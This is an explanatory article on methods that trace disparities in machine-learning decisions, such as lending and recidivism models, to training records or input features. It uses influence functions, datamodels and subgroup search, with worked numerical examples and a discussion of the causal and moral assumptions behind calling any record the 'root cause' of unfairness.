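# Tracing unfair model outputs to training data and input features: the methods and the causal and moral assumptions they need

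## What does it mean to trace an unfair output to its source?

Banks and employers use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan or an interview, and some courts use them to judge who is likely to reoffend. The outputs of these models often differ between groups. For example, women may receive fewer favourable outputs than men, or a model may make errors more often for people of one race than for others. A measured difference of this kind is called a disparity, a term that does not imply the difference is unfair.

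Some methods for explaining disparities score each record the model was trained on, while others score each piece of information the model receives about a person. People then tend to call whatever scores highest the source, or even the root cause, of the unfairness. How far that label is justified depends on what the scores measure.

### A lending model

Suppose a bank wants a model to decide who gets small personal loans. Its files on past borrowers are the training examples. Each file contains features, such as income, existing debts, years in the present job and postcode. It also contains a label, the outcome the model should predict, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. After training, the parameters stay fixed. The model then predicts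 a label from each new applicant's features, and the bank lends to those whose predicted label is 1.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that is legally or morally suspect as a basis for unequal treatment. If the bank leaves it out of the files, other features usually still allow someone to predict it. In a city where people of different races live in different districts, for example, postcode can help predict race. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls leaving the attribute out "fairness through unawareness" and rejects it for this reason. A feature that carries information about a protected attribute is called a proxy feature. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) gives zip code as a possible proxy for race, personality tests for disability and résumé keywords for gender.

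The data can also have label bias, which is systematic error in the recorded outcomes that differs between groups. Suppose the bank's staff recorded a default after 30 days of missed payments for one group but after 90 days for everyone else. Two borrowers who behaved identically could then have different labels, and a model that matched the labels perfectly would reproduce the difference. Real data can mislead in less obvious ways. The UCI Adult dataset, a standard research benchmark, pairs facts about people with whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the income figures are for households, so being a married man is associated with high income regardless of what the man himself earns.

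### Three fairness metrics

A is the protected attribute, with groups 0 and 1. Y is the true outcome (1 if the person would repay), and Ŷ, read "Y-hat", is the model's output (1 to grant the loan). Pr(X | Z) is the probability of X among the people for whom Z holds.

- Demographic parity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Both groups get loans at the same rate.
- Equal opportunity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1). People who would repay get loans at the same rate in both groups.
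- Predictive parity: Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1). Among the people who get loans, the same share repays in both groups.

The size of the disparity is the gap between the two sides, which analysts usually estimate on test data not used in training. Here is a made-up set of decisions.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 60 |
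| Got a loan | 50 | 50 |
| Got a loan and would repay | 36 | 48 |
| Loans per applicant | 50% | 50% |
| Loans per applicant who would repay | 60% | 80% |
| Share of loans repaid | 72% | 96% |

Demographic parity holds exactly. Equal opportunity fails by 20 percentage points: the bank turns away 24 of the 60 reliable applicants in group 0, but only 12 of the 60 in group 1. Predictive parity also fails, because 14 of the loans in group 0 go to people who will default, compared with 2 in group 1. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection to demographic parity and note that the result can occur without anyone intending it, when the bank has few past files on one group and the model is therefore worse at identifying that group's good borrowers.

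The groups in the table repay equally often. When they don't, the metrics start to pull against one another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the constraint. Let p be the share of a group whose true outcome is 1, let PPV be the quantity that predictive parity equalises, and let TPR be the quantity that equal opportunity equalises. The share of people with outcome 0 who nevertheless receive output 1 is then

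p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If PPV and TPR are 0.8 for both groups, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other repay, the formula gives false positive rates of 30% for the first group and about 13% for the second. Equal opportunity and predictive parity both hold, but a would-be defaulter in the first group is more than twice as likely to get a loan as one in the second. No adjustment of the model can equalise PPV, TPR and the false positive rate across the groups without making the model perfect or useless.

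Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in the United States. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so any tool with predictive parity would have some imbalance in its error rates between the two groups. Explaining a model's unfairness therefore requires choosing a metric first, and a record or feature that widens one gap may well narrow another.

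All three metrics share a further limit. An analyst can calculate them from Y, Ŷ and A alone, without looking at the features or asking how the data came about. This is convenient, but Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations with different underlying structures can produce identical statistics, so no test of this type can tell them apart, even though people might have quite different intuitions about their fairness.

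### Scoring records and scoring inputs

Training data attribution methods score training examples by their effect on a trained model's behaviour. The basic method is to delete one example, retrain the model from scratch, and measure the disparity again. The change in the disparity is that example's score. A bank with 100,000 training examples would have to train 100,000 models to score them all. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that people avoid this retraining by using influence functions, which use calculus to estimate the effect of a small change in one example's weight.

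Feature attribution keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes its inputs to find which ones account for a difference in outputs. The bank might replace every applicant's postcode with the same reference value, run the model again, and see how much of the gap in loan rates remains. Because features interact, many methods use Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages a feature's added contribution over every possible order of introducing the features.

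*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two families rely on the same few techniques: perturbing something, taking gradients (rates of change), or fitting a simple linear approximation. Even so, a good answer from one family doesn't make the other unnecessary.

To see why, suppose the bank copies every one of its files, so that each appears twice, and trains the model again. A standard model that minimises its average error ends up with the same parameters, so every feature keeps the same score. But deleting any single file now has roughly half the effect, because its copy is still there. Feature scores depend on the finished model and the people the bank applies it to, and many different training histories could have produced that model. A file's score, in turn, is for the file as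 a whole. If the bank learns that file 4,071 widened the gap, it still doesn't know whether the file did so through the weight on postcode or the weight on income.

Pradhan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model trained on the Adult data. They imagine a developer who runs a feature-based tool on a wrong prediction for an unmarried woman, and the tool ranks her gender and unmarried status highest. Their own system, Gopher, searches the training data instead, and one of the groups it identifies is husbands who work for the federal government for less than 40 hours a week. The developer could not have worked out the second finding from the first, because the woman doesn't belong to that group and the husbands' records matter only through their effect on the model during training.

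A low feature score for the protected attribute does not prove that the groups fare equally. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 articles on explanation and fairness, finds this inference in published work, and rejects it. A low score is not sufficient for demographic parity, because other features can act as proxies for the attribute. Nor is it necessary, since a lender might have to use the attribute deliberately to equalise loan approval rates where the groups differ in their true outcomes.

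### Conditioning and intervention

Proxy features raise the distinction between conditioning on a variable and intervening on it, which much of the later argument depends on. Conditioning means looking only at the cases where the variable happens to have a certain value, while intervening means setting it to that value from outside.

Suppose some of the bank's files date from when loan officers made the decisions, and an analyst wants to know whether postcode affected those decisions. The city has a northern and a southern half, and the two groups are equal in size. The north is home to 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. The officers approved 60% of applicants from group 1 and 30% from group 0, and ignored address. If the analyst conditions on postcode by sorting the files into north and south, the approval rate is 54% in the north and 36% in the south, a gap of 18 points. An intervention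 would instead change the postcode on every form before the officers saw it and leave everything else the same. With every postcode set to north, the officers would have approved 45% of all applicants. This rate is written Pr(approved | do(north)), and it would also have been 45% with every postcode set to south, so intervening on postcode shows no gap.

A causal graph makes the reason visible. It is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. The graph for this story is

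postcode ← group → approval.

Group membership affects both where people live and how the officers treat them, so postcode and approval are correlated even though neither affects the other. To represent an intervention on a variable in a causal graph, we delete every arrow that points into that variable, fix its value, and follow the remaining arrows. Fixing postcode removes the arrow from group membership to postcode, and no arrow leads out of postcode, so approval does not change.

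Now suppose instead that the officers ignored group and went by address, approving 54% of northerners and 36% of southerners. The graph becomes

group → postcode → approval.

The table of postcodes and approvals is the same as before, but rewriting the forms would now change the decisions. With only those two columns, the analyst can't tell which explanation is true. A column for group would settle this toy case, since the approval rates by group would be about 50% and 40% rather than 60% and 30%, but real files rarely record everything that matters.

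The same distinction applies to feature attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) separates scores for how forcing a feature to a baseline value changes a prediction from scores for how observing the feature's value shifts the expected prediction. A feature that a model never uses can get a substantial score of the observing type because it is correlated with one that the model does use. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues on causal grounds that only the forcing type attributes an output properly, though not everyone agrees. Even the forcing type can mislead a reader about the source of an unfair output. If a model's output depends on postcode, and postcode depends on group, the output is attributed to postcode. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), this can hide a protected attribute further up the causal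 chain.

### Three questions in one word

When someone at the bank asks for the source of the gap in loan rates, they might want to know what they could change to narrow it. They might also be asking what happened in the world to produce it, or what is wrong and what somebody ought to put right.

Explanation methods compute what would happen if something were altered. Pradhan and colleagues are unusually explicit about this. They call a set of training records a "root cause" of bias if deleting the set and retraining lowers the chosen fairness measure without pushing it below zero. The set's "causal responsibility" is the proportion by which the measure falls, so a drop from 0.20 to 0.15 counts as 25%. This is a real causal claim that one can test by retraining. But the intervention is on a dataset, and the definition does not address how the records came to be as they are.

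Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that a training example's influence depends on which behaviour is measured, how the training data is altered and how the model is retrained. They varied these choices one at a time on a classifier of clothing pictures that was small enough to compute the effects accurately. Deleting examples produced different rankings from giving them extra weight. Rankings based on one further training step had almost nothing in common with those based on training until the model settled again. Two methods can therefore disagree about which examples matter most without either being wrong.

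It is harder to determine what happened in the world. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) points out that a measure based only on associations cannot identify the mechanism, even with unlimited data; doing so requires a correct causal graph. Inferring that graph can be unreliable. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used procedures for inferring causal graphs on the same Adult data and got conflicting results. One graph had a direct arrow from sex to salary and many indirect routes through variables such as marital status and working hours. Another had the same direct arrow but no route from race to salary. In the third, the only fully directed route among the attributes they examined began at marital status. An auditor who ran only one of these procedures could, in good faith, report a finding that the other two do not support.

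Even a correct causal graph would not settle what is unfair. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Suppose everyone agrees that group membership affects education and education affects lending. Zanna and colleagues observe that one person may see education as a legitimate reason for the difference in lending, while another may see it as the result of accumulated disadvantage. More data won't settle that dispute, because the two may agree on every fact.

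The three questions can have quite different answers in a single bank. If the bank deletes a few hundred files on group 1 borrowers who repaid on time and then retrains its model, the new model will probably rate group 1 lower, which narrows the gap in loan rates. Under Pradhan and colleagues' definition, those files are then a root cause of the bias, even though they contain no errors and the borrowers did nothing wrong. In the same bank, a branch manager might have spent years sending group 0 applicants home without giving them a form. That may be the worst thing in the bank's history and much of the reason the model handles group 0 badly, but it left no files to delete or score.

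## How do influence functions score training examples by their effect on a disparity?

Influence functions let the bank score every file without retraining its model for each one. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* traces the technique to 1970s work in robust statistics, which studies how far a single observation can move an estimate. To apply the technique to fairness, the bank also calculates how much the change in the model's parameters would change the gap between groups.

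### From one example's weight to the gap

Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on training example i, which measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts that example's label. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize the total loss. At that minimum the total loss is flat in every direction, so the individual examples' gradients, gᵢ = ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂), sum to zero.

Now give example i a weight w and leave every other example with a weight of 1. The best parameters depend on w, and they satisfy

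Σⱼ≠ᵢ ∇ℓⱼ(θ(w)) + w ∇ℓᵢ(θ(w)) = 0.

Differentiating this equation with respect to w, at w = 1, gives gᵢ + H dθ/dw = 0, and therefore

dθ/dw = −H⁻¹gᵢ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from the minimum. Where the loss curves sharply, a small change in the parameters raises the total loss a lot, so one example shifts them only a little.

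Deleting the example takes w from 1 to 0. The method assumes that the rate of change at w = 1 holds all the way down, so it estimates that the parameters move by +H⁻¹gᵢ. If M(θ) is the disparity, measured on people outside the training set, the chain rule then gives the score:

estimated change in M from deleting example i = ∇M(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

A negative score means that deleting the example should narrow the gap. (Some papers score extra weight instead of deletion, which reverses the sign.)

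Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, point out that H⁻¹∇M is the same for every training example, so a computer can calculate it once and then score each example with one dot product. The main difficulty is the size of the Hessian, which has 10,000 entries for a model with 100 parameters and a trillion for a model with a million. Sattigeri and colleagues avoid storing it by updating an estimate of H⁻¹∇M as they go through the training examples.

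The derivation also assumes that the loss function is smooth and bowl-shaped, and that training reaches its lowest point. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no predictions from tables of data, meets these conditions well. The estimates can be very inaccurate for deep neural networks, which do not meet them.

"Influence function" also has another meaning in the fairness literature. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, keep a trained model fixed and compute how its disparity would change if the population it is applied to contained slightly more people of a certain kind. Their influence function can help a bank that has bought a model and moved into a new market, but it does not score training examples.

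### A worked example with four records

Suppose the bank wants a model to set credit limits. Let x be a customer's income in units of $25,000, and let y be the limit that staff gave the customer, in thousands of dollars. The bank has four past records, written (x, y): (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 3) and (1, 0). It fits the line y = θx by least squares, so the loss on a record is ½(y − θx)². The best slope is

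θ̂ = Σxy / Σx² = 9/10 = 0.9.

New applicants from group 1 have an average x of 2, and those from group 0 have an average of 1. The gap in average limits is therefore 2θ − θ = θ, which is 0.9, or $900. The gap rises one for one with θ, so ∇M = 1. The Hessian is Σx² = 10.

For the record (2, 3), the model predicts 1.8, which is 1.2 too low. The record's gradient is −x(y − θ̂x) = −2.4, so deleting it would change θ by an estimated −2.4/10 = −0.24, and the estimated gap is 0.66. If the bank deletes the record and refits the line, the slope is 3/6 and the actual gap is 0.5.

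| Record deleted | Leverage | Estimated gap | Gap after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| (2, 1) | 0.4 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| (2, 3) | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The estimates rank the records correctly but understate the larger changes. The formula divides by 10, the curvature with all four records in place, and (2, 3) contributes 4 of that 10. Without (2, 3), the curvature is 6, so the same pull of 2.4 moves the slope by 0.4. A record's leverage is its share of the curvature, here x²/10. In least squares, the true change is exactly the estimate divided by one minus the leverage: −0.24/0.6 = −0.4 for (2, 3), and 0.09/0.9 = 0.1 for (1, 0).

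Leverages in a least-squares model add up to the number of parameters. With 100,000 files and 100 parameters, the average leverage is 0.001, so the correction for a typical file is tiny. The correction matters for unusual files and when the bank deletes many files at once.

For example, suppose the bank deletes both customers with x = 2. Adding their scores gives −0.24 + 0.16 = −0.08, for an estimated gap of 0.82. Refitting gives a gap of 0.5, so the real change is five times the estimate. The two records had a combined leverage of 0.8, and each score assumes the other record remains in the data. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for each pair of examples to correct this kind of error. It also notes that the examples with the highest separate scores tend to resemble one another, so a list of the top few can be largely repetitive. *Groups Don't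 Move as One* (2026) also criticises simple sums for hiding structure within a group, and warns against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples.

A record's score also does not depend on whether the officer acted wrongly. The customer behind (2, 3) may have had a spotless repayment history, and any fair officer would have set the limit at $3,000. Or the officer may have been doing a favour for a friend, and the proper limit was $1,000. The score is −0.24 in both cases because the record is the same.

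The score can even mislead an analyst who is looking for discrimination. Suppose (1, 0) is a customer from group 0 whom an officer refused out of prejudice. Deleting that record raises the gap to 1.0, because the refusal made the slope less steep, and a steeper slope benefits the group with higher incomes most. An analyst who ranked the records by influence would therefore list the one act of discrimination among those that reduce the disparity.

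A smaller gap also doesn't mean that anyone is better off. Deleting (2, 3) cuts the average limit from $1,800 to $1,000 for group 1 and from $900 to $500 for group 0.

The calculation did not use the group membership of the four past customers. The bank needs to know group membership only for the people on whom it measures the gap, which is useful because old files often lack the protected attribute. *FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2022) builds on this property with a two-stage training method that needs the attribute only for a separate validation set.

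In *DIVINE*, Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of fairness scores on an example almost as small. They placed four points at the corners of a square, with one group on the left and the other on the right, and added an outlier further away. A logistic regression classified all five correctly. They then planted a sixth point with a label that clashed with its neighbours. The new model classified five of the six correctly, and its unfairness rose from 0 to 1 on a scale that runs to 2. The outlier ranked first by effect on the loss, while the planted point ranked first by effect on unfairness, so the fairness score was not just a measure of how unusual a record was. But Bhatt and colleagues knew the sixth point was bad because they had planted it, not because of its score.

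### Why yes-or-no decisions need a stand-in

The credit limit in the example varies smoothly with θ, but an approval decision does not. Suppose the bank issues a card to everyone whose predicted limit is at least $1,500. At θ = 0.9, the cut-off is x ≈ 1.67. A tiny change in θ moves the cut-off only slightly, so no decision changes unless an applicant is right at it. The approval rate is therefore a step function of θ, with a slope that is zero on each step and undefined at each jump. As a result, ∇M is zero almost everywhere, and every training example scores zero.

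Researchers therefore replace the approval rate with a smooth quantity. For demographic parity, Sattigeri and colleagues use the gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities. For equal opportunity, *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence* (Li and Liu, 2022) uses the gap between the groups' average losses among people whose true label is favourable.

The smooth gap, which compares average predicted probabilities, can differ from the gap in actual decisions. Suppose the bank approves anyone with a predicted probability of at least 0.5. In one group everybody has a probability of 0.6, and in the other 60% have a probability of 1 and 40% have a probability of 0. The average is 0.6 in both groups, so the smooth gap is zero, yet the bank approves all of the first group and only 60% of the second. Scores computed from the smooth gap would miss this disparity,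 so it matters which of the two gaps an experiment reports.

### Choosing new weights for the training data

Li and Liu use the scores to decide how much to reduce each record's weight. They suspect that much unfairness comes from label bias, so they think an ideal method would reduce the weight of mislabelled records and leave the rest unchanged.

For every record they compute one influence score for the fairness gap and another for the model's loss on a validation set. Let wᵢ be the fraction of its weight that record i loses. They then solve a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which everything is a weighted sum:

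- make the total Σwᵢ as small as possible,
- while the fairness scores, each multiplied by wᵢ, add up to exactly enough to close the gap,
- the loss scores, multiplied in the same way, do not add up to an increase,
- and every wᵢ lies between 0 and 1.

Finally, Li and Liu retrain the model with the new weights. They prove that some reweighting lowers the estimated gap without raising the estimated loss, provided that the gap can still fall, that the gap and the loss depend on the parameters in different directions, and that the training records are varied enough. Because the directions differ, some change in the parameters reduces the gap without increasing the loss, and a varied training set contains a mixture of records that produces that change. The guarantee covers only the influence estimates, so Li and Liu add two adjustable constants to the programme and tune them on the validation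 set.

They tested the method on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, Communities and Crime (violent crime rates in US communities) and German Credit. The training sets ranged from 600 to 22,622 records. In most cases the gap shrank while accuracy held steady or rose slightly, whereas most of the eight rival methods lost accuracy when they improved fairness. Demographic parity remained harder to achieve. In Adult, 31% of men and 11% of women have the favourable label, so even a model that predicted every label correctly would have a gap of 20 percentage points.

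Li and Liu also checked the scores by retraining. On the Adult dataset, they deleted 500 randomly chosen records one at a time, and the estimates closely matched the real changes, as expected when a typical record has very little leverage. When they deleted 250 records at a time, the estimates still correlated strongly with the real changes, but the errors grew.

The results are weaker evidence for the theory about labels. Li and Liu found that flipping the labels of the chosen records changed the fairness loss more than reducing their weight did. But flipping an influential label will usually have a large effect whether or not the original label was right. The Adult dataset has no second, more trustworthy label to check the original against.

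Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to small neural networks in *IFFair*. On Adult, it cut the demographic parity gap from 19.3 to 16.8 percentage points with no real loss of accuracy. On COMPAS, it cut the gap from 16.0 to 10.3 points and lost about one point of accuracy. These results support the claim that a model can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy, although large gaps remain. Yang and colleagues got no valid results from the method on three other datasets, even with logistic regression. Li and Liu had not used those three, so the software may be at fault rather than the method.

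*IFFair* scores each record by the difference between its effects on the two groups' losses, and then reduces the weight of records that help one group at the other's expense. With logistic regression on seven datasets and four fairness measures, the more flexible of its two versions cut the disparity by more than half in 19 of the 28 combinations. On the neural networks, it did slightly worse than Li and Liu's method for demographic parity on Adult (17.3 points) and better on COMPAS (8.4), so the ranking of the two methods seems to depend on the data.

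### Editing a model and trimming its data

Li and Liu still have to retrain the model once, but Sattigeri and colleagues avoid retraining. They find the training examples that most increase the disparity, estimate how deleting each one would change the model's parameters (H⁻¹gᵢ), and add those changes to the parameters. In the four-record example, the bank would change θ from 0.9 to 0.66. "Infinitesimal jackknife" is an older name for this kind of approximation.

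In theory, deleting every example that increases the gap gives the lowest estimated gap. But the approximation gets worse as more examples are deleted, so only the most influential ones are removed, and their number is chosen by checking the gap on a validation set.

Removing the 500 most influential examples in this way reduced the demographic parity gap on test data from 0.18 to 0.01 for Adult. On Californian census records, where the task was to predict who has public health insurance, the gap between black and white residents fell from 0.22 to 0.01. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people have rated for toxicity, the gap between comments that mention Muslims and all other comments fell from 0.17 to 0.03.

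The toxicity models were built on BERT, a language model from 2018, and performed poorly even before editing. Editing lowered their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on toxic and harmless comments, by at most about two points, but it started at only 57% to 60%, and guessing would score 50%.

These results are good for a repair, but they are weaker evidence about the training data, because nobody deleted the examples and retrained. An edit can work well even if it poorly estimates what deletion would have done. In the four-record case, setting θ to 0.66 gives a gap of 0.66, but a model trained without the record has a gap of 0.5. Sattigeri and colleagues also tuned the size of the edit to minimize the validation gap.

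In *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) deleted up to 5% of the training records and retrained logistic regression models on Adult, a bank marketing dataset, celebrity photographs and online comments. Deleting records by their influence on fairness reduced the disparity, most clearly where it had been large, while deleting the same number at random did not.

They next examined a change of population, training on 18,000 Californian income records from 2014 and testing on records from California in 2018, Michigan in 2014 and Michigan in 2018. They calculated influence on a validation set that resembled the new population. Deleting 600 records, about 3% of the total, made an ordinary model competitive with methods designed for fairness. Because the validation set resembles the population the model will be applied to, a record's score depends on that population,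 and the same Californian record could widen the gap in Michigan but narrow it in California.

Chhabra and colleagues then studied attacks in which an attacker added false records, equal to 10% of the training data, to make the model less fair. The defender then trimmed up to 10% of the combined data. The table gives the size of the demographic parity gap under the stronger of two attacks.

| Dataset | Before the attack | After the attack | After trimming |
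|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.117 | 0.268 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS | 0.281 | 0.168 | 0.048 |
| Drug use | 0.371 | 0.501 | 0.142 |

Accuracy changed by less than two points in each case. In all three datasets the gap fell well below its level before the attack. Removing only the false records would have returned it to that level, so the trimming very probably removed genuine records too. Chhabra and colleagues say openly that they are not trying to discover which records the attacker planted. The method could undo the damage without that information, even though someone was to blame for the disparity.

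### When training already includes a fairness penalty

Many developers reduce disparities by adding a penalty to the training objective, so that training minimises the loss plus λ times a measure of unfairness. In *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, Wang, Wang and Liu (2022) give a formula that splits each training example's influence under such a penalty into one part from the ordinary loss and one from the penalty.

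They avoid the Hessian by imagining that training takes one small step backwards, undoing the example's last contribution. For demographic parity, the penalty's part of the influence of training example i on the model's output for person j is

λ (η/n) αᵢ Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here η is the step size and n is the number of training examples. αᵢ is +1 if example i is in the favoured group and −1 if it is in the other. Θ, the neural tangent kernel, measures how far a training step on one example moves the output for another.

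The label of example i does not appear in this formula, so it can affect the score only through its small influence on the trained model. For demographic parity, then, a fairness score of this type gives almost no information about whether a particular record's label is correct.

Wang and colleagues then add up each example's effect on the penalty and delete the examples with the lowest scores, the opposite of what Chhabra and colleagues do. The procedures are compatible because their scores measure different things. In Wang and colleagues' method, a high score means that the penalty works strongly through that example, so keeping it makes the penalty more effective.

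They tried this on Adult, on photographs of smiling and unsmiling celebrities, and on online comments, training with the penalty after each round of deletions. On Adult, the disparity fell substantially once less than 40% of the data remained, and accuracy held up until about 20% remained. Below 10%, the disparity rose sharply again. On the comments, the model made no useful predictions with less than 20% of the data. The best balance between accuracy and disparity on Adult came from deleting 60% to 80% of the records, and it would be odd to call that many low-scoring records the source of the disparity.

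### Predicting outputs from the make-up of the training set

Influence functions start from a finished model and ask how it would respond to a small change in weights. A datamodel instead predicts a model's output directly from the list of examples in its training set. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, use datamodels of a simple form. If D is the set of training examples and z is a test case, the predicted output is

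Σᵢ∈D τᵢ(z),

where τᵢ(z) is a fixed number for each training example. The output is the model's confidence in the correct answer, on a logarithmic scale. If τᵢ(z) is negative, including example i makes the model less likely to get z right.

The most direct way to find these numbers is to train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a regression to their outputs. To save time, Jain and colleagues instead use TRAK, which computes the numbers from gradients and averages them across trained models, typically 100. In TRAK, a matrix built from the gradients replaces the Hessian, so the two approaches are more similar in practice than their definitions suggest. Averaging helps with neural networks because two training runs on the same data can produce different models.

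They also have a different goal, which is to raise accuracy for whichever group the model serves worst. That accuracy can rise only if people in that group get better predictions, whereas a gap can close because the better-off group does worse, as partly happened when the bank deleted (2, 3).

The procedure averages τᵢ over the validation cases in each group and then combines these averages, giving more weight to groups where the model's loss is high. It deletes every training example whose combined score is negative and retrains. Like influence functions, it needs group labels only for the validation set. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of ordinary training and balancing. Balancing deletes examples at random until all groups are the same size, and it needs group labels for the whole training set.

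| Task | Ordinary training | Balancing | Datamodel selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young or old, from a photograph | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| Blond or not, from a photograph | 45.9% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Land or water bird, from a photograph | 57.9% | 85.5% | 87.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 67.2% | 67.8% | 76.0% |

Other methods do slightly better on three of the four tasks, so the datamodel selection method's advantage is more that it removes few examples. In the age task, young women and old men made up 40,000 of the 50,000 training photographs. Balancing the groups required deleting 30,000 photographs, while the datamodel method did better after deleting about 10,000. Some majority photographs evidently harmed the minority groups more than others did.

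Jain and colleagues looked at the photographs with the worst scores. Many showed young people with grey hair or old people with stubble, and a large fraction had wrong labels, such as platinum blond hair recorded as grey. These mistakes were visible in the photographs, but a wrongly set credit limit in a bank's files looks like any other number, so checking it means finding out how the officer arrived at it.

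## Can the responsible data be described as a subgroup, a wrong label or an altered record?

If a bank scores 100,000 files, its staff can't read them all. They need to know what the high-scoring files have in common and whether anything in them is wrong. Some researchers therefore look for a subgroup of people whose records account for much of a disparity. Others ask how the disparity would change if a record had a different label or described a different kind of person.

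### Searching for a subgroup

Gopher, a system Pradhan and colleagues built in 2021, describes a set of training records by a pattern, which is a list of conditions that a record must meet, such as "female and under 45".

Their definition of a root cause (any set whose deletion lowers the gap without reversing it) admits too much on its own. If the bank deletes its whole training set, the model can only guess at random, and random guesses favour neither group. The whole training set is therefore a root cause. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that such an answer explains nothing, so they rank patterns by

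interestingness = responsibility / support,

where responsibility is, as before, the proportion by which the gap falls, and support is the share of the training data that fits the pattern. A pattern that covers 5% of the data and halves the gap scores 10, while one that covers half the data and removes the gap entirely scores 2.

Retraining for every possible pattern would take too long, so Gopher estimates each pattern's effect with influence functions, including a correction for interactions between records. It starts with single conditions and discards any that cover less than 5% of the data. It then joins the remaining conditions into longer patterns, keeping each one only if its estimated effect is larger than that of both patterns it came from. It skips patterns that overlap heavily with one already on the list. On the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 bank customers, Gopher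 searched 2,770 candidates in under two seconds when patterns could have up to three conditions, and 62,955 in about 25 minutes when they could have up to six.

Pradhan and colleagues then deleted the records that fit the top three patterns, one pattern at a time, and retrained the model. They compared people under 45 with older people in the German data, and men with women in Adult. In the third dataset, which covers 72,548 police stops in New York, they compared races, and the model predicts whether officers frisked the person. Each cell gives the share of the training data deleted and the resulting fall in the demographic parity gap.

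| Dataset | First pattern | Second pattern | Third pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 5.0% of data, gap falls 55.2% | 6.3%, falls 35.8% | 5.1%, falls 14.8% |
| Adult | 7.9%, falls 12.0% | 6.3%, falls 11.0% | 7.4%, falls 6.0% |
| Stop-and-frisk | 16.9%, falls 25.6% | 13.0%, falls 13.7% | 7.0%, falls 8.2% |

In the German data, deleting at most 50 people, all women aged 45 or over, removed more than half the gap. The second pattern covered men aged 45 or over who had duly paid back all their credit.

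A subgroup description is much easier to use than a list of scores, but several descriptions may fit the same scores. As a comparison, Pradhan and colleagues also divided the data into subgroups by fitting a decision tree to the scores of individual records. On the German data, the tree split first on age when they trained the model with one software library, and on the instalment rate when they used another. An analyst with the second tree would have investigated instalments first.

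### Is the Adult pattern a fault in the data?

Pradhan and colleagues interpret the Adult result as a fault in data collection, because the household income figures inflate the apparent earnings of married people and the data contain more married men than married women.

This explanation comes from outside Gopher. *Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018) made the point earlier, using a tool that looks for variables behind a difference between groups. Adjusting for variables such as marital status and education reduced the gap between the shares of men and women with high incomes from 19 percentage points to about two, and marital status accounted for most of the change. The explanation came from the definition of the income field, which records the adjusted gross income on a person's tax form. Couples can file jointly, so the figure "could be household income".

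Other researchers describe the same data differently. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces the records to the 1994 Current Population Survey, a US government survey, and matches 13 of the 15 variables exactly. It treats the label as one person's income. *D-BIAS* (2022), a paper on an interactive tool for finding and reducing bias, notes that most men in the data are married and most women single, and attributes this to sampling bias. If so, the problem is which people are in the dataset, and their recorded incomes may be accurate.

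Gopher's scores cannot settle this disagreement. If the husbands did earn the recorded amounts themselves, the dataset and every pattern's score would be the same, but the supposed fault would not exist.

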